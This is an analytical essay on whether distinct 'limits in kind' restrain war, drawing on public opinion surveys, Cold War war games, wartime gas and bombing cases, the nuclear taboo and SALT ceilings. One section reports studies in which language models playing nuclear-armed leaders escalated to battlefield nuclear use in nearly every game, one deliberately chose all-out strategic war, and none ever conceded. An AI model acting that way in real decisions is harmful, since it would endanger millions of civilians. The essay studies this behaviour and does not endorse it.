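Making a strike nuclear lowered approval more than raising the deaths from "some" to "a massive amount". Estimates by Allison and colleagues imply that a nuclear strike killing "some" people would score about 1.8, and a conventional strike killing "a massive amount" about 2.2. However, Allison and colleagues rank casualties first, and 71 per cent of respondents said that casualties were very important to them, while only 58 per cent said the same of the weapon. When respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike that would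 probably work and a non-nuclear one that was less likely to, 76 per cent chose the non-nuclear one.

This is good evidence that a difference in kind matters apart from differences of degree, but it is less clear evidence that the line falls where Schelling put it. The largest gap in the table is between cluster munitions and chemical weapons, and the gap between biological and nuclear weapons is less than a third as large. The Americans surveyed seem to have drawn their main line around weapons of mass destruction as a group, while judging nuclear weapons somewhat worse than the rest.

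The number of deaths also affected approval less when the strike was nuclear. Raising deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" lowered approval of a conventional strike by 0.72 points, but of a nuclear strike by only 0.30. Schelling, who doubted that anyone could stop at ten nuclear weapons, would have expected something like this. But nuclear strikes were already rated near the bottom of the scale, so their ratings had less room to fall.

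The damage was not perfectly constant either. Respondents may have imagined more deaths when a nuclear weapon killed "many" people than when a conventional one did, and may have added radioactive fallout that the description left out. Fear of retaliation is another possible explanation. Respondents thought a Chinese counter-attack was about as likely after a conventional strike (87 per cent) as after a chemical one (88 per cent), and slightly more likely after a biological strike than after a nuclear one, but they may well have expected a worse counter-attack after a nuclear strike. The researchers didn't ask how bad it would be.

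### Gas or nuclear weapons

Researchers disagree about which class of weapon people dislike most. In *The lesser evil?*, Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf (2023) surveyed 2,350 Americans and Britons and found more aversion to chemical strikes than to nuclear ones, even though respondents correctly judged nuclear weapons to be more destructive. One possible reason is that people associate chemical weapons with outlaw governments, an association that Allison and colleagues did not bring up in their own survey.

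Both surveys support the idea that people judge weapons by class, but their disagreement is a problem for a theory of tacit limits. If small changes in a scenario can reverse which of two well-known classes people consider worse, rivals who both want to respect the most serious limit might have different limits in mind.

Some of the aversion is also insincere. Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022), in *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, used list experiments, which let people express an unpopular opinion indirectly, and estimated that 10 to 17 per cent of Americans misstate their view of using chemical weapons when asked directly. Surveys may therefore overstate how many people object to a weapon. This matters less for a tacit limit than for a moral theory, because someone who only pretends to respect a limit still makes others think that people respect it. A leader is more likely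 to drop the pretence in a war, when they may stop worrying about disapproval.

### When the alternative is losing soldiers

Respondents in the factory survey could refuse the nuclear option without giving up much. A 2013 study by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino had found much weaker resistance to using nuclear weapons against an al-Qaeda affiliate. As Allison and colleagues recount, respondents preferred a more effective nuclear strike to a less effective conventional one. Those who opposed nuclear use mainly feared that it would set a precedent and lead to nuclear strikes on the United States. This fear is close to Schelling's worry about precedent, but it is a calculation about consequences, which a big enough military advantage can outweigh.

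Two of the three, Sagan and Valentino, then posed a harder choice to a representative sample of Americans in July 2015, using a story modelled on the decision to bomb Hiroshima (Stanford News, 2017). Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war, and the president can either send troops to march on Tehran or bomb an Iranian city. Sagan and Valentino (2017) concluded in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* that most Americans put protecting their own troops and winning the war first, even if that meant killing millions of foreign civilians with nuclear weapons. Sagan said in a talk that about 60 per cent approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians and save 20,000 American soldiers, and that almost as many approved when the strike would kill two million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

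In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) used the same story to measure how support for a nuclear strike changes with the number of American soldiers at risk. They surveyed 2,957 Americans in the autumn of 2024, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. When the story didn't mention American losses, 13.8 per cent preferred a nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians to continuing the ground war. More than 20 per cent preferred the strike when the ground war would kill 100 American soldiers, and 50 per cent did when it would kill 40,000. Support for a strike killing two million rose more slowly, from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent.

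The public as a whole did not abandon the limit at any particular number of soldiers saved. Individuals may still have such a threshold. If one person would accept a nuclear strike to save 1,000 soldiers and another only to save 30,000, support across the sample will still rise smoothly. But a government trying to guess when its rival's public would accept a strike would find no obvious number.

Slovic and colleagues then offered everyone both nuclear strikes, one killing 100,000 and the other two million, along with the ground war. Among people who had at first seen only the larger strike, total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6 to 40.0 per cent. Of those who had chosen the ground war, 169 switched to the smaller strike, which one respondent described as "kind of like a bargain". Among people who had at first seen only the smaller strike, total support barely changed, from 31.6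 to 32.2 per cent.

By the end, both groups had the same three options, yet support for a nuclear strike was about eight percentage points higher in the group that had first considered killing two million people. This fits Schelling's fear that smaller nuclear weapons would make the line easier to cross. The test is indirect, though, because the researchers changed the expected deaths by moving the target rather than reducing the explosive yield, and even the less deadly strike would kill 100,000 civilians. A nuclear shell fired at troops in a desert might get more support, or it might get less because people would see less reason to break the rule for so little.

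In the Iran story, choosing the bomb over the invasion changes who dies and how long the war lasts as well as the weapon, so the story doesn't cleanly test limits of kind against limits of degree. It is better evidence of how much people will sacrifice to keep a limit. Their willingness depends on the sacrifice, but about 70 per cent of all the choices in the 2024 survey were for the ground war.

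Another difference is that Iran in the scenario can't retaliate with nuclear weapons, whereas China and Russia could. Schwartz, writing in Lawfare, reported that between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents in American and Indian surveys supported nuclear use, even by a foreign country, but again the targets had no nuclear weapons. Allison and colleagues think this difference may help explain why their respondents were so much more reluctant. They also suggest that having several non-nuclear weapons to choose from made the nuclear one look less necessary. Since the surveys differ in all these ways, we can't say how much of the reluctance comes from the weapon and how much from the enemy's ability to retaliate.

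### Games with officials

Members of the public don't decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and they may not think as officials do. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found substantial differences between the two groups in *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes*. War games can show how people closer to the decision behave, and the players, unlike survey respondents, usually have to respond to an opponent.

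Schelling took part in many such games in the early 1960s and described them in an interview with the broadcaster WGBH. Military and civilian officials from Washington, and sometimes from other NATO governments, formed a red team and a blue team, while a control team ran the crisis. A typical game began with an uprising in East Germany that grew into a threat to the Western garrisons in Berlin. The organisers of his first game expected the war to go nuclear so fast that they set out to study events at the headquarters of the American bomber force. But after many games, hardly anything had happened there, because the players rarely came close to using nuclear weapons.

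The control team even fed both sides false information to provoke them, but this rarely worked. Schelling credited this partly to the tradition that nuclear weapons were different. But he also thought that senior American officials were too cautious to be reckless with any weapons, even in a game. If he was right, the games are weaker evidence about the nuclear threshold than they seem, since the same officials might have held back from many other actions too.

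Players on both sides also kept to a second limit. They believed that American and Soviet soldiers should never shoot at each other, and that once they did, it was war. The red team therefore preferred to confront the Americans with East German troops. This too was a limit in kind, since it depended on which country's soldiers were fighting and not on how much force they used. It may explain some of the nuclear restraint, because players who avoided direct fighting seldom reached the point where nuclear weapons would have been useful.

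Another game tested a plan that France, Britain, West Germany and the United States had agreed for handling a crisis in three stages, with certain decisions fixed in advance for each. After two and a half days the players concluded that the plan had mainly changed what they argued about. They debated which stage they were in instead of what to do next, and used the same arguments. The three numbered stages were not clear limits because the allies hadn't settled how to recognise when one had ended, even though they could talk freely and were on the same side.

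Schelling described these games from memory. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) used declassified records of games that senior American officials played during the Cold War, and found similar restraint. Players held back partly because they feared nuclear retaliation, but also because they worried about their reputations or thought conventional weapons would work better.

Only some of these motives depend on a line between nuclear and conventional weapons. An official who thinks conventional bombs will destroy the target more reliably has a reason to choose them even without a taboo. Worry about reputation does depend on the line, because the official expects other people to condemn a nuclear attack more than a conventional attack of the same size. Fear of retaliation may or may not depend on it. The official might fear matching damage, or might believe that the enemy would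 treat the first nuclear shot, however small, as permission to use its own nuclear weapons.

The officials in Schelling's games and the public in Sagan and Valentino's work faced different problems, which may explain why the officials were reluctant to use nuclear weapons despite the public approval that Sagan and Valentino found. In the games, the opponent was a nuclear power, and each team could expect a response to whatever it did. People in the factory survey were also considering a nuclear-armed enemy, and they too were reluctant. Testing whether officials are more restrained than the public when the public is least restrained would require a game in which officials fight a non-nuclear state and lose thousands of soldiers.

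Games also have weaknesses. Organisers have seldom run exactly the same scenario twice, so it is hard to separate the effect of a limit from that of a particular story or group of players. A game also cannot reproduce the fear of a real crisis, as Anderson (2022) points out in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*. He quotes Robert Kennedy's recollection that the Cuban missile crisis brought out unexpected strengths in some of the president's advisers and overwhelmed others. Real pressure could therefore make leaders more or less careful than the players.

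### Crises played by AI models

Language models feel no such fear, as far as anyone knows, and researchers can run them through the same crisis repeatedly. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models were given the options as verbal descriptions, without numbers showing how severe each one was.

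At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in all but one of the games (95 per cent). In the exception, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. All three models took the step from conventional to nuclear weapons, even though they described it in their written reasoning as a difference in kind.

The models mostly did keep to a higher line, between battlefield use and all-out strategic war. Strategic war broke out in three games. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less violent move, but the simulation's accident rule, which occasionally replaced a move with a more violent one, turned it into strategic war. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash chose strategic war deliberately. Claude Sonnet 4 threatened a strategic nuclear strike in 64 per cent of its games but never launched an all-out war. Payne describes the line as a firebreak, a gap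 that is supposed to stop escalation from one class of action to the next, set much higher than human strategists have usually put it.

These results count against the idea that a limit works because both sides see a difference in kind. They are less of a problem for Schelling's fuller theory, in which each side must also expect the other to hold back. The models had little reason to expect that, since after one side took a nuclear step (including threats and signals), the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time. The higher line also had an advantage besides being a difference in kind, because all-out war, like zero, was at one end of the scale.

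The design of the games probably encouraged escalation. They had winners and losers, some scenarios included a warning that a player's opportunity might not come again, and 12 of the 21 games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. This may reflect how the models reason, or it may be because the games offered no reward for a peaceful compromise.

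Comparing these games with Schelling's is also risky because the human players never faced Payne's scenarios. Payne cites a fairer comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who put language models and national security experts through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

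Payne suggests that the models may lack the horror that restrains people, or may have learned from Cold War writings that treated battlefield nuclear weapons as usable. He adds that people have had nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, and that their restraint might also fail under pressure that no crisis has yet produced.

The three companies have since released stronger models, and Payne's percentages are a poor guide to how the newer ones would play. Some tendencies may carry over, because he saw similar differences between earlier models from the same companies in a simpler game about cooperation. But the model that was most restrained without a deadline used nuclear weapons in every game with one, so a newer model's restraint in one scenario is weak evidence about what it would do in another.

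## Case histories of wartime limits on weapons and targets

Schelling developed his claim with two successes in mind. Neither side used gas on the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War, and both sides observed limits in Korea. Because the claim was built on those cases, it needs to be tested on others, including limits that were about as easy to recognise but failed. For each case, we need to know whether the limit was distinct, whether anyone broke it, whether more violations followed, and what else could explain the outcome.

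### Three limits in one war

*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) compares three limits that Britain and Germany both wanted to keep in 1939. They had agreed not to sink merchant or passenger ships by submarine without first ensuring the safety of the people on board, and not to bomb undefended cities and civilians. They had also exchanged pledges not to use gas first. The limit on submarines collapsed within weeks and the limit on bombing within a year, but the limit on gas lasted until Germany surrendered. All three were limits in kind, and the same two governments were fighting the same war, so differences in the stakes can't explain why one limit lasted and the other two didn't.

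On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner Athenia and killed 112 people. Hitler had ordered restraint because submarine attacks had helped bring the United States into the previous war. He at first believed that no German submarine could have done it. The submarine's captain claimed he had taken the liner for an armed ship, zigzagging without lights. But the evening was clear, the Athenia was neither zigzagging nor unlit, and he had come close enough to see that it carried no guns. Britain treated the sinking as deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which broke the spirit of the rules. German submariners cited those measures when they asked for permission to attack freely, and by October they were largely doing so.

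The limit on bombing lasted longer, even though Britain soon broke it. British aircraft bombed the German town of Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May 1940, possibly by accident, and the government approved a bombing offensive four days later. Germany had said that its restraint depended on Britain's, yet it did not retaliate. Hitler reportedly assumed that somebody had acted rashly. On 24 August, twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and hit the city instead, killing four people. The next day Churchill called for retaliation, and about 100 British bombers set off for Berlin.

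There were breaches of the limit on gas too, but both sides tried to overlook them. Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge in 1939, killing some German soldiers. German commanders decided that the Polish high command hadn't ordered it, and stopped their own foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941 they received five reports of Soviet gas attacks and had twelve soldiers with mustard gas wounds, but conceded only that perhaps a single gas bomb had fallen. At Bari in Italy, German bombs hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The gas killed many people, and the Allies censored the medical reports. At Anzio, a German shell hit an Allied store of chemical weapons, and a cloud of gas drifted towards the German lines. The German commander accepted the Allied commander's word that it was an accident.

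Legro attributes these differences to organisational culture, meaning a service's settled beliefs about the right way to fight. German submarine crews had trained to attack trade, and their commanders explained the rules to them only on the eve of war. The Royal Navy thought of submarines mainly as scouts and as a threat to warships. In its first serious submarine accident of the war, one British submarine sank another. In December 1939 a British submarine sighted a German liner at close range and surfaced to stop and search it, as the rules required, although it could easily have fired a torpedo.

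The Royal Air Force had taught since the First World War that bombing could break an enemy's morale, while the German air force mainly expected to support the army. Churchill had already asked in July about bombing Berlin, with 1 September as a planning date, so the raid on London may have given him an excuse to do it. Neither army liked gas. It would have slowed the fast advances that German generals were planning, and British officers remembered it as a weapon that let civilian chemists interfere in their battles.

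### What a distinct line leaves unexplained

Schelling said that a tacit limit needs to be distinct, not that every distinct limit will hold, so two failures out of three don't refute him. But they do show that distinctness explains little about which limits last. Diplomats also did much to establish the three limits, and had written the rules on submarines and gas into treaties before the war. The comparison therefore tests whether a limit lasts, but provides little evidence about how rivals would find one without communicating.

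A defender of Schelling could argue that the limit on gas was the clearest of the three. An airman aiming at a refinery may hit a city by accident, but he can't drop mustard gas unless someone has loaded it. The term "merchant ship" was also vaguer than it sounds. In September 1939 a German naval staff officer proposed letting captains sink darkened ships without warning in waters where only the British sailed, provided the captains wrote in their war diaries that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Historians still disagree about whether Warsaw and Rotterdam, which Germany bombed before the raid on London, were defended cities and therefore legitimate targets.

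This is a fair point about accidents, but it doesn't explain the responses to them. A cloud of mustard gas is easier to recognise as a breach than a few stray bombs, yet commanders overlooked the gas. RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the American air force, defines escalation as crossing a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. In these cases the victim had some choice about what to consider significant. That weakens the argument from precedent, since a government that wants to keep a limit can choose not to treat a breach as one.

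Legro tested his theory against three others on seven episodes, asking which would have predicted an accident or an escalation. His theory, based on organisational culture, was right about all seven, and none of the others was right about more than three. In *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*, he describes decisions about force in war as "least likely" cases for such a theory, because most scholars expect outside pressures to shape them more than a service's habits do. This makes the theory's success more impressive, but the seven episodes come from one war, and judging what a theory would have predicted leaves some room for discretion.

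His theory also explains who broke a limit first better than it explains what happened next. By the spring of 1940 British submarines were also attacking merchant ships without restriction, although the Royal Navy had a low opinion of that kind of warfare. The American navy had neglected it before the war as well, but ordered unrestricted submarine attacks on Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor. Reciprocity and military need can evidently overcome culture once a limit has been broken.

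Fear of retaliation is the main rival explanation for the restraint on gas. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but its experts assumed the Allies had them too. When Churchill asked in 1944 about using gas on Germany, his military advisers opposed it, partly because high explosives and incendiaries were already achieving what they wanted. But both sides could also retaliate with ordinary bombs, and they bombed each other's cities anyway. Fear of retaliation probably worked for gas because the armed services had little desire to use it.

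### Tear gas in Vietnam

In Vietnam the United States tried a version of the rule "some gas", which Schelling thought too open-ended to serve as a tacit limit. In March 1965 reporters revealed that American and South Vietnamese forces were using tear gas and other irritants. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, replied that police commonly used these gases against riots and that the United States was not embarking on gas warfare.

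Officials defended tear gas as a humane way to deal with fighters who had mixed with civilians. Soldiers soon found other uses for it, such as driving enemy troops out of tunnels and bunkers so that guns and bombs could kill them. The army bought several thousand tons. From 1962 to 1971 American aircraft also sprayed about 75 million litres of herbicide on forests and crops. In 1967 some 5,000 American scientists petitioned President Johnson to stop using chemicals against people and crops, arguing that each use of one such weapon weakened the barriers against the others.

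The permitted uses of tear gas expanded as predicted. American forces were first allowed to use it to spare civilians, and later to help kill soldiers. But they did not go on to use lethal gas, although it might have been effective in tunnels. Even after some gas was allowed, a second limit held between gases that irritate and gases that kill.

The United States later retreated some of the way. President Nixon renounced the first use of lethal and incapacitating chemicals in 1969. In 1975 the country joined the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against gas warfare, and President Ford gave up most first use of herbicides and tear gas in war. American troops could still use herbicides to clear plants around their own bases and use tear gas defensively to save lives, for example against rioting prisoners or to rescue a downed pilot. Protest explains this retreat better than a slippery slope,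 which wouldn't predict it. In 1969 the United Nations General Assembly had voted 80 to 3 that the protocol covered tear gas and herbicides, with the United States voting against.

Elsewhere, tear gas did come before lethal gas. France and Germany both used irritants in the first months of the First World War, and Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915. Japan began with irritants in China in 1937 and used mustard gas within about two years. These sequences suggest that using tear gas can lead to using lethal gas, but a government already prepared to use lethal gas may simply start with the mildest gas it has. Historians studying a lethal attack also look for earlier uses of tear gas, and have less reason to record uses that no lethal attack followed.

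The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, regulates tear gas according to its purpose. Police may use riot-control agents, but no member may use them "as a method of warfare". The treaty defines these agents as chemicals that quickly irritate or disable people and whose effects soon disappear, but it does not define a method of warfare, and the United States has kept its 1975 exceptions. Even the definition of a chemical weapon involves degree, because a country may hold toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes only in types and quantities that suit those purposes.

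Negotiators who had years to work could write such a rule, much as Schelling expected, but it is harder to keep on a battlefield. In 2024, the United States accused Russia of using tear gas and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops. The treaty's inspectors later found tear gas in samples from the front.

### Lethal gas in Iraq and Syria

The war between Iran and Iraq is a test of whether one breach destroys a limit, in this case the limit on lethal gas. Iraq reportedly used tear gas against Iranian troops in 1982, mustard gas in 1983 and the nerve agent tabun in 1984. United Nations investigators confirmed the attacks, and the Security Council objected but imposed no penalty. In 1988 Iraqi forces gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed several thousand civilians.

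In the Iran-Iraq War, events went much as Schelling would have feared. Each step met little resistance and was followed by a worse one. But Iran does not appear to have replied with gas on nearly the same scale, and other countries did not start treating gas as an ordinary weapon. Iraq itself did not use gas on the American-led coalition in 1991, though it still did not respect the limit. The coalition could have done far more damage in return, possibly with nuclear weapons.

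In Syria, the United States tried to defend the limit on chemical weapons with a threat. President Obama said in August 2012 that he would change his calculations if he saw "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moving or in use. His wording changed the limit from zero to an unspecified amount, although the vagueness may have been accidental. The Syrian government made several small chemical attacks in the following months. In August 2013 it fired rockets containing sarin, a nerve agent, into the suburbs of Damascus, killing at least several hundred people.

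Obama threatened air strikes, then accepted a Russian proposal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up its declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. By 2014 government helicopters were dropping chlorine. Syria could legally possess chlorine because it has many civilian uses, and the attacks usually killed few people at a time. These were salami tactics against a limit of kind, exploiting both the limit's disputed boundary and the small scale of most attacks. When the government used sarin again in 2017, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at an airbase. After another chemical attack in 2018, the United States, Britain and France launched strikes.

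So these breaches spread within each war but much less from one war to the next. Almost every state now belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments concluded four years after the Iran-Iraq war ended. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles. The attack on Halabja probably helped the campaign for the treaty. A breach can strengthen a limit by reminding people why they wanted it, whereas the argument from precedent implies that a breach weakens it.

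Schelling's theory is about what two particular rivals expect of each other, so a defender of the theory might say that only the understanding between Iraq and Iran had collapsed. That fits the facts, but it makes the argument from precedent much less alarming than if the first breach ended the limit for everyone.

### How nuclear weapons came to seem different

No government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and this is the most often cited success of Schelling's theory. He discussed it at length in *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, his 2005 Nobel lecture in economics. The lecture's best evidence that the line between nuclear and other weapons was real is that John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, wanted to get rid of it. Dulles told the National Security Council in February 1953 that the United States should break down "this false distinction". In October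 he complained of a "taboo" on using atomic weapons and said that the government had to remove it somehow.

The Eisenhower administration tried to treat nuclear weapons like any others. A policy document declared them as available as other munitions, and Eisenhower said in 1955 that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Schelling thinks such statements were more exhortation than policy, and that a convention that exists in people's minds is hard to abolish by announcement. Supporters of a taboo may exaggerate its strength, but Dulles had no reason to do so, because the taboo obstructed his own policy.

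However, the taboo can't explain all the restraint that came before it. Schelling doesn't recall anyone in the American government wanting to protect a tradition of non-use during the Korean War. That tradition grew out of decisions that leaders had made for other reasons. *Arms and Influence* argues that a government that wanted to stay free to use nuclear weapons would have had a strong case for using them in Korea, even without any military need, to stop people from seeing them as a separate class.

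The line between nuclear and conventional weapons has held even where their explosive power overlaps. The Davy Crockett, a nuclear battlefield weapon that the American army deployed in the 1960s, had a warhead equivalent to between 10 and 20 tons of TNT. In 2017 the United States dropped a conventional bomb equivalent to about 11 tons of TNT on a tunnel complex in Afghanistan, and news coverage soon faded. A nuclear explosion of the same size would have been one of the most important events of the century. This supports Schelling's view that the distinction rests on convention, although even a tiny nuclear weapon also leaves radiation behind.

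### The neutron bomb and peaceful explosions

Some people worried that special kinds of nuclear explosion would blur the line. The neutron bomb was a small weapon meant to kill with radiation while doing comparatively little damage to buildings. Opponents argued in the early 1960s, and again under President Carter, that commanders would be tempted to use it where they would never use another nuclear weapon, and that this would lead to the use of larger ones. Schelling calls this argument "surely valid" but leaves open whether it should have been decisive.

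He also says that the opposition kept the bomb from getting past the design stage, but Carter only postponed production, and President Reagan ordered it in 1981. The United States built neutron warheads, kept them at home and dismantled them after the Cold War. Nobody used one, so possessing a weapon that blurs the line wasn't enough to break it. But the warheads were designed to stop Soviet tanks in Europe, and the Soviet Union never attacked, so the temptation the critics feared never arose.

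Schelling feared that peaceful nuclear explosions would accustom people to the bomb. They are a better test because governments carried them out. In the 1970s, engineers proposed generating electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns to make steam. Schelling recalls that arms controllers and energy experts unanimously dismissed the idea, as though the objections were too obvious to state.

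The United States carried out 27 tests in its programme of peaceful nuclear explosions between 1961 and 1973. The Soviet Union set off more than a hundred, some to create reservoirs or put out fires at gas wells. The inhibition against using nuclear weapons seems to have survived these explosions, and Schelling thought it had grown stronger over these decades. Most of the explosions were underground and in remote places, so they may have done little to make nuclear explosions familiar. But they did damage the limit separating countries that had the bomb from those that did not. India described its first nuclear test in 1974 as a peaceful explosion, and so acquired the ability to make a bomb without admitting that it had joined the countries that had one.

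### Taboo, deterrence and usefulness

Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999) argues that leaders have refrained from using nuclear weapons partly because they came to see them as morally unacceptable, and that deterrence alone is a wrong or incomplete explanation. Her 2007 book of the same name examines American leaders' decisions about using them against Japan in 1945, in Korea, in Vietnam and in the Gulf War of 1991. In 1945 they had few misgivings about using the bomb as a special kind of weapon, but by 1991 they hardly considered using it.

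Deterrence is a simpler explanation for restraint between the superpowers, since each could expect the other to retaliate. According to an article on the defence website War on the Rocks, a taboo almost certainly exists but is unlikely to prevent nuclear use by itself. Yet nuclear powers have also refrained from using nuclear weapons against enemies that couldn't retaliate with them. Tannenwald cites Britain, which did not use them against Argentina in the Falklands in 1982. Schelling adds the Soviet Union, which lost a long war in Afghanistan without, he thinks, anyone even considering nuclear weapons.

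These cases weaken the deterrence explanation, but they also fit Schelling's theory less well than he suggests. Argentina and the Afghan fighters had no nuclear weapons, so they had no nuclear restraint to offer in return. If Britain and the Soviet Union were observing a convention, it was with the rest of the world. A better example of tacit bargaining in the lecture is the build-up of non-nuclear forces in Europe. Soviet officials insisted throughout the 1960s that any war there would be nuclear, while spending heavily on aircraft that could deliver conventional bombs. Schelling reads this as an unacknowledged agreement with the United States to be able to fight without nuclear weapons.

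Leaders may also have judged nuclear weapons to be of little use in the wars they were fighting. In 1967 a group of scientists advising the American government concluded that nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage in Vietnam, where the enemy offered few large targets, and that American bases would be very vulnerable if the other side acquired them too. During the Gulf War, Colin Powell, the most senior American military officer, had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. They found that seriously damaging even one armoured division spread across the desert would take a considerable number of nuclear weapons. Powell later wrote that he had the study destroyed. The finding supports this explanation, but Powell's decision to destroy the study suggests that military usefulness was not his only concern.

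*Nuclear Shibboleths* argues that scholars have sorted these explanations too crudely into rational and moral ones. It separates two rational considerations, the drawbacks of using nuclear weapons and the credibility of threats involving them, and stresses that people can contest and change moral norms. These distinctions matter most for accurate, low-yield weapons. Leaders who hold back because of the destruction and condemnation that would follow have less reason to refrain from using a weapon that kills few civilians. But a weapon's size shouldn't matter to leaders who regard all nuclear weapons as one class, unless somebody persuades them to define that class differently.

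To tell the explanations apart, we would need a case in which a government had a target that only nuclear weapons could destroy, few civilians were nearby, and the government did not fear retaliation. Schelling describes a situation in the 1950s that could have come close to this, but China did not attack. If China had sent an invasion fleet against Taiwan or the nearby island of Quemoy, Eisenhower might have approved small nuclear weapons against ships and beachheads, and Dulles might have welcomed the chance to dispel the taboo.

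### What a few cases can establish

| Limit | Was the line distinct? | Did anyone cross it? | Did the crossing spread? | What else could explain the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1939 | Fairly | Yes | Yes, within weeks | German training; the value of cutting off trade |
| Bombing of cities, 1940 | Less so | Yes | Yes, after a delay | British air doctrine; inaccurate bombing |
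| Gas in Europe, 1939–45 | Very | In small incidents | No | Fear of retaliation; armies' dislike of gas |
| Lethal gas in Vietnam | Fairly | Not by American forces | Use of tear gas grew | Protest and political cost |
| Gas in the Iran-Iraq war | Very | Yes | Within the war | Iran's weakness; no penalty |
| Gas in Syria | Very for sarin, less for chlorine | Yes | Within the war | Rebels unable to retaliate; late penalties |
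| Nuclear weapons since 1945 | Very | No | Not applicable | Deterrence; few suitable targets |

The three rows on gas in Europe, Iraq and Syria are the most informative because they concern nearly the same limit. "No gas" was as distinct in 1983 as in 1943, and more countries had agreed to it. The limit held when both sides could retaliate and failed when only one could, so distinctness can't explain the difference. This is compatible with Schelling's view that a distinct limit helps rivals who both want one, but it is evidence against expecting a distinct limit alone to restrain a government that sees an advantage in breaking it and expects no serious response.

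Seven cases are too few to support much more than this, and they aren't independent. The same generals decided about gas and bombing, and memories of the First World War influenced all three limits in 1939. A RAND study of how Britain and Germany came to bomb cities acknowledges that relying on a single war unavoidably biased it. It adds that if great powers had recently fought a war and resisted the pressure to escalate, that war might have revealed reasons for restraint that were missing or hidden in this one.

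The long nuclear peace is also weaker evidence of a strong limit on nuclear use than it seems. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within the decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the powers drastically cut their arsenals, and he was wrong. But if the chance of nuclear use had been 1 per cent in every year since 1945, the chance of eighty years without any would still have been about 45 per cent. At 3 per cent a year, it would have been about 9 per cent. The record rules out the most pessimistic estimates, but it doesn't show whether the limit is strong or the world has been fairly lucky.

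These cases also can't show that limits in kind do better than numerical ones, since none of the seven is numerical. The two sides in 1939 never tried to hold each other to 500 tons of bombs a month, and Iraq and Iran never settled on a quota of gas shells. Schelling would say they didn't try because no such number stood out. He may be right, but governments that had spent years drafting rules on submarines and gas had little reason to look for one.

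## Numerical limits in arms control

Numerical limits are common in arms control, where governments have capped missiles, battleships, test explosions and the enrichment of uranium. Most of these limits were set by treaties, and Schelling's claim was about tacit limits, so a treaty that works doesn't refute it. But the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have several times kept to a numerical limit when no treaty in force required it. Those cases are the most serious challenge to the strong reading of his claim.

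None of these cases was wholly tacit, because diplomats had negotiated every number beforehand. The two sides had help finding each limit but much less help keeping to it. The table lists the cases from most explicit to most tacit.

| Limit | Legal status | What the two sides had promised |
|---|---|---|
| 150 kilotons for underground tests, 1976–90 | Signed, not yet ratified | Both said they would observe it |
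| SALT II ceiling of 1,320 launchers, 1979–86 | Signed, never ratified | Each would observe it if the other did |
| SALT I freeze on missile launchers, after October 1977 | Expired | Matching statements of restraint |
| New START ceiling of 1,550 warheads, after February 2026 | Expired | A conditional promise from Russia, none from the United States |

### The SALT ceilings

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a five-year agreement in 1972 that froze each side's launchers for long-range missiles. On land, the United States kept 1,054 and the Soviet Union about 1,600, which were the numbers each had built or begun building by then. Nobody would have written down either number in one of Schelling's puzzles, but the status quo can make a number stand out when nothing else about it does.

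When one side stops at a number, the other doesn't always stop there too. The United States stopped at 1,054 ICBM launchers in 1967 and made no secret of the total, but the Soviet Union, which was then behind, kept building until it had more.

The freeze ran until October 1977. In the 1974 *Vladivostok Agreement*, the two leaders had planned for a new treaty to replace it that month, but the treaty wasn't ready in time. Each government then announced that it would do nothing inconsistent with the old agreement as long as the other showed similar restraint. The Soviet navy kept withdrawing older missile submarines as it launched new ones, to stay under its ceiling. A government that meant to ignore the expired limit would have kept the older submarines. But this was tacit bargaining only in a weak sense, because the two sides were still negotiating, had a standing commission for complaints,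 and had said publicly what they would do.

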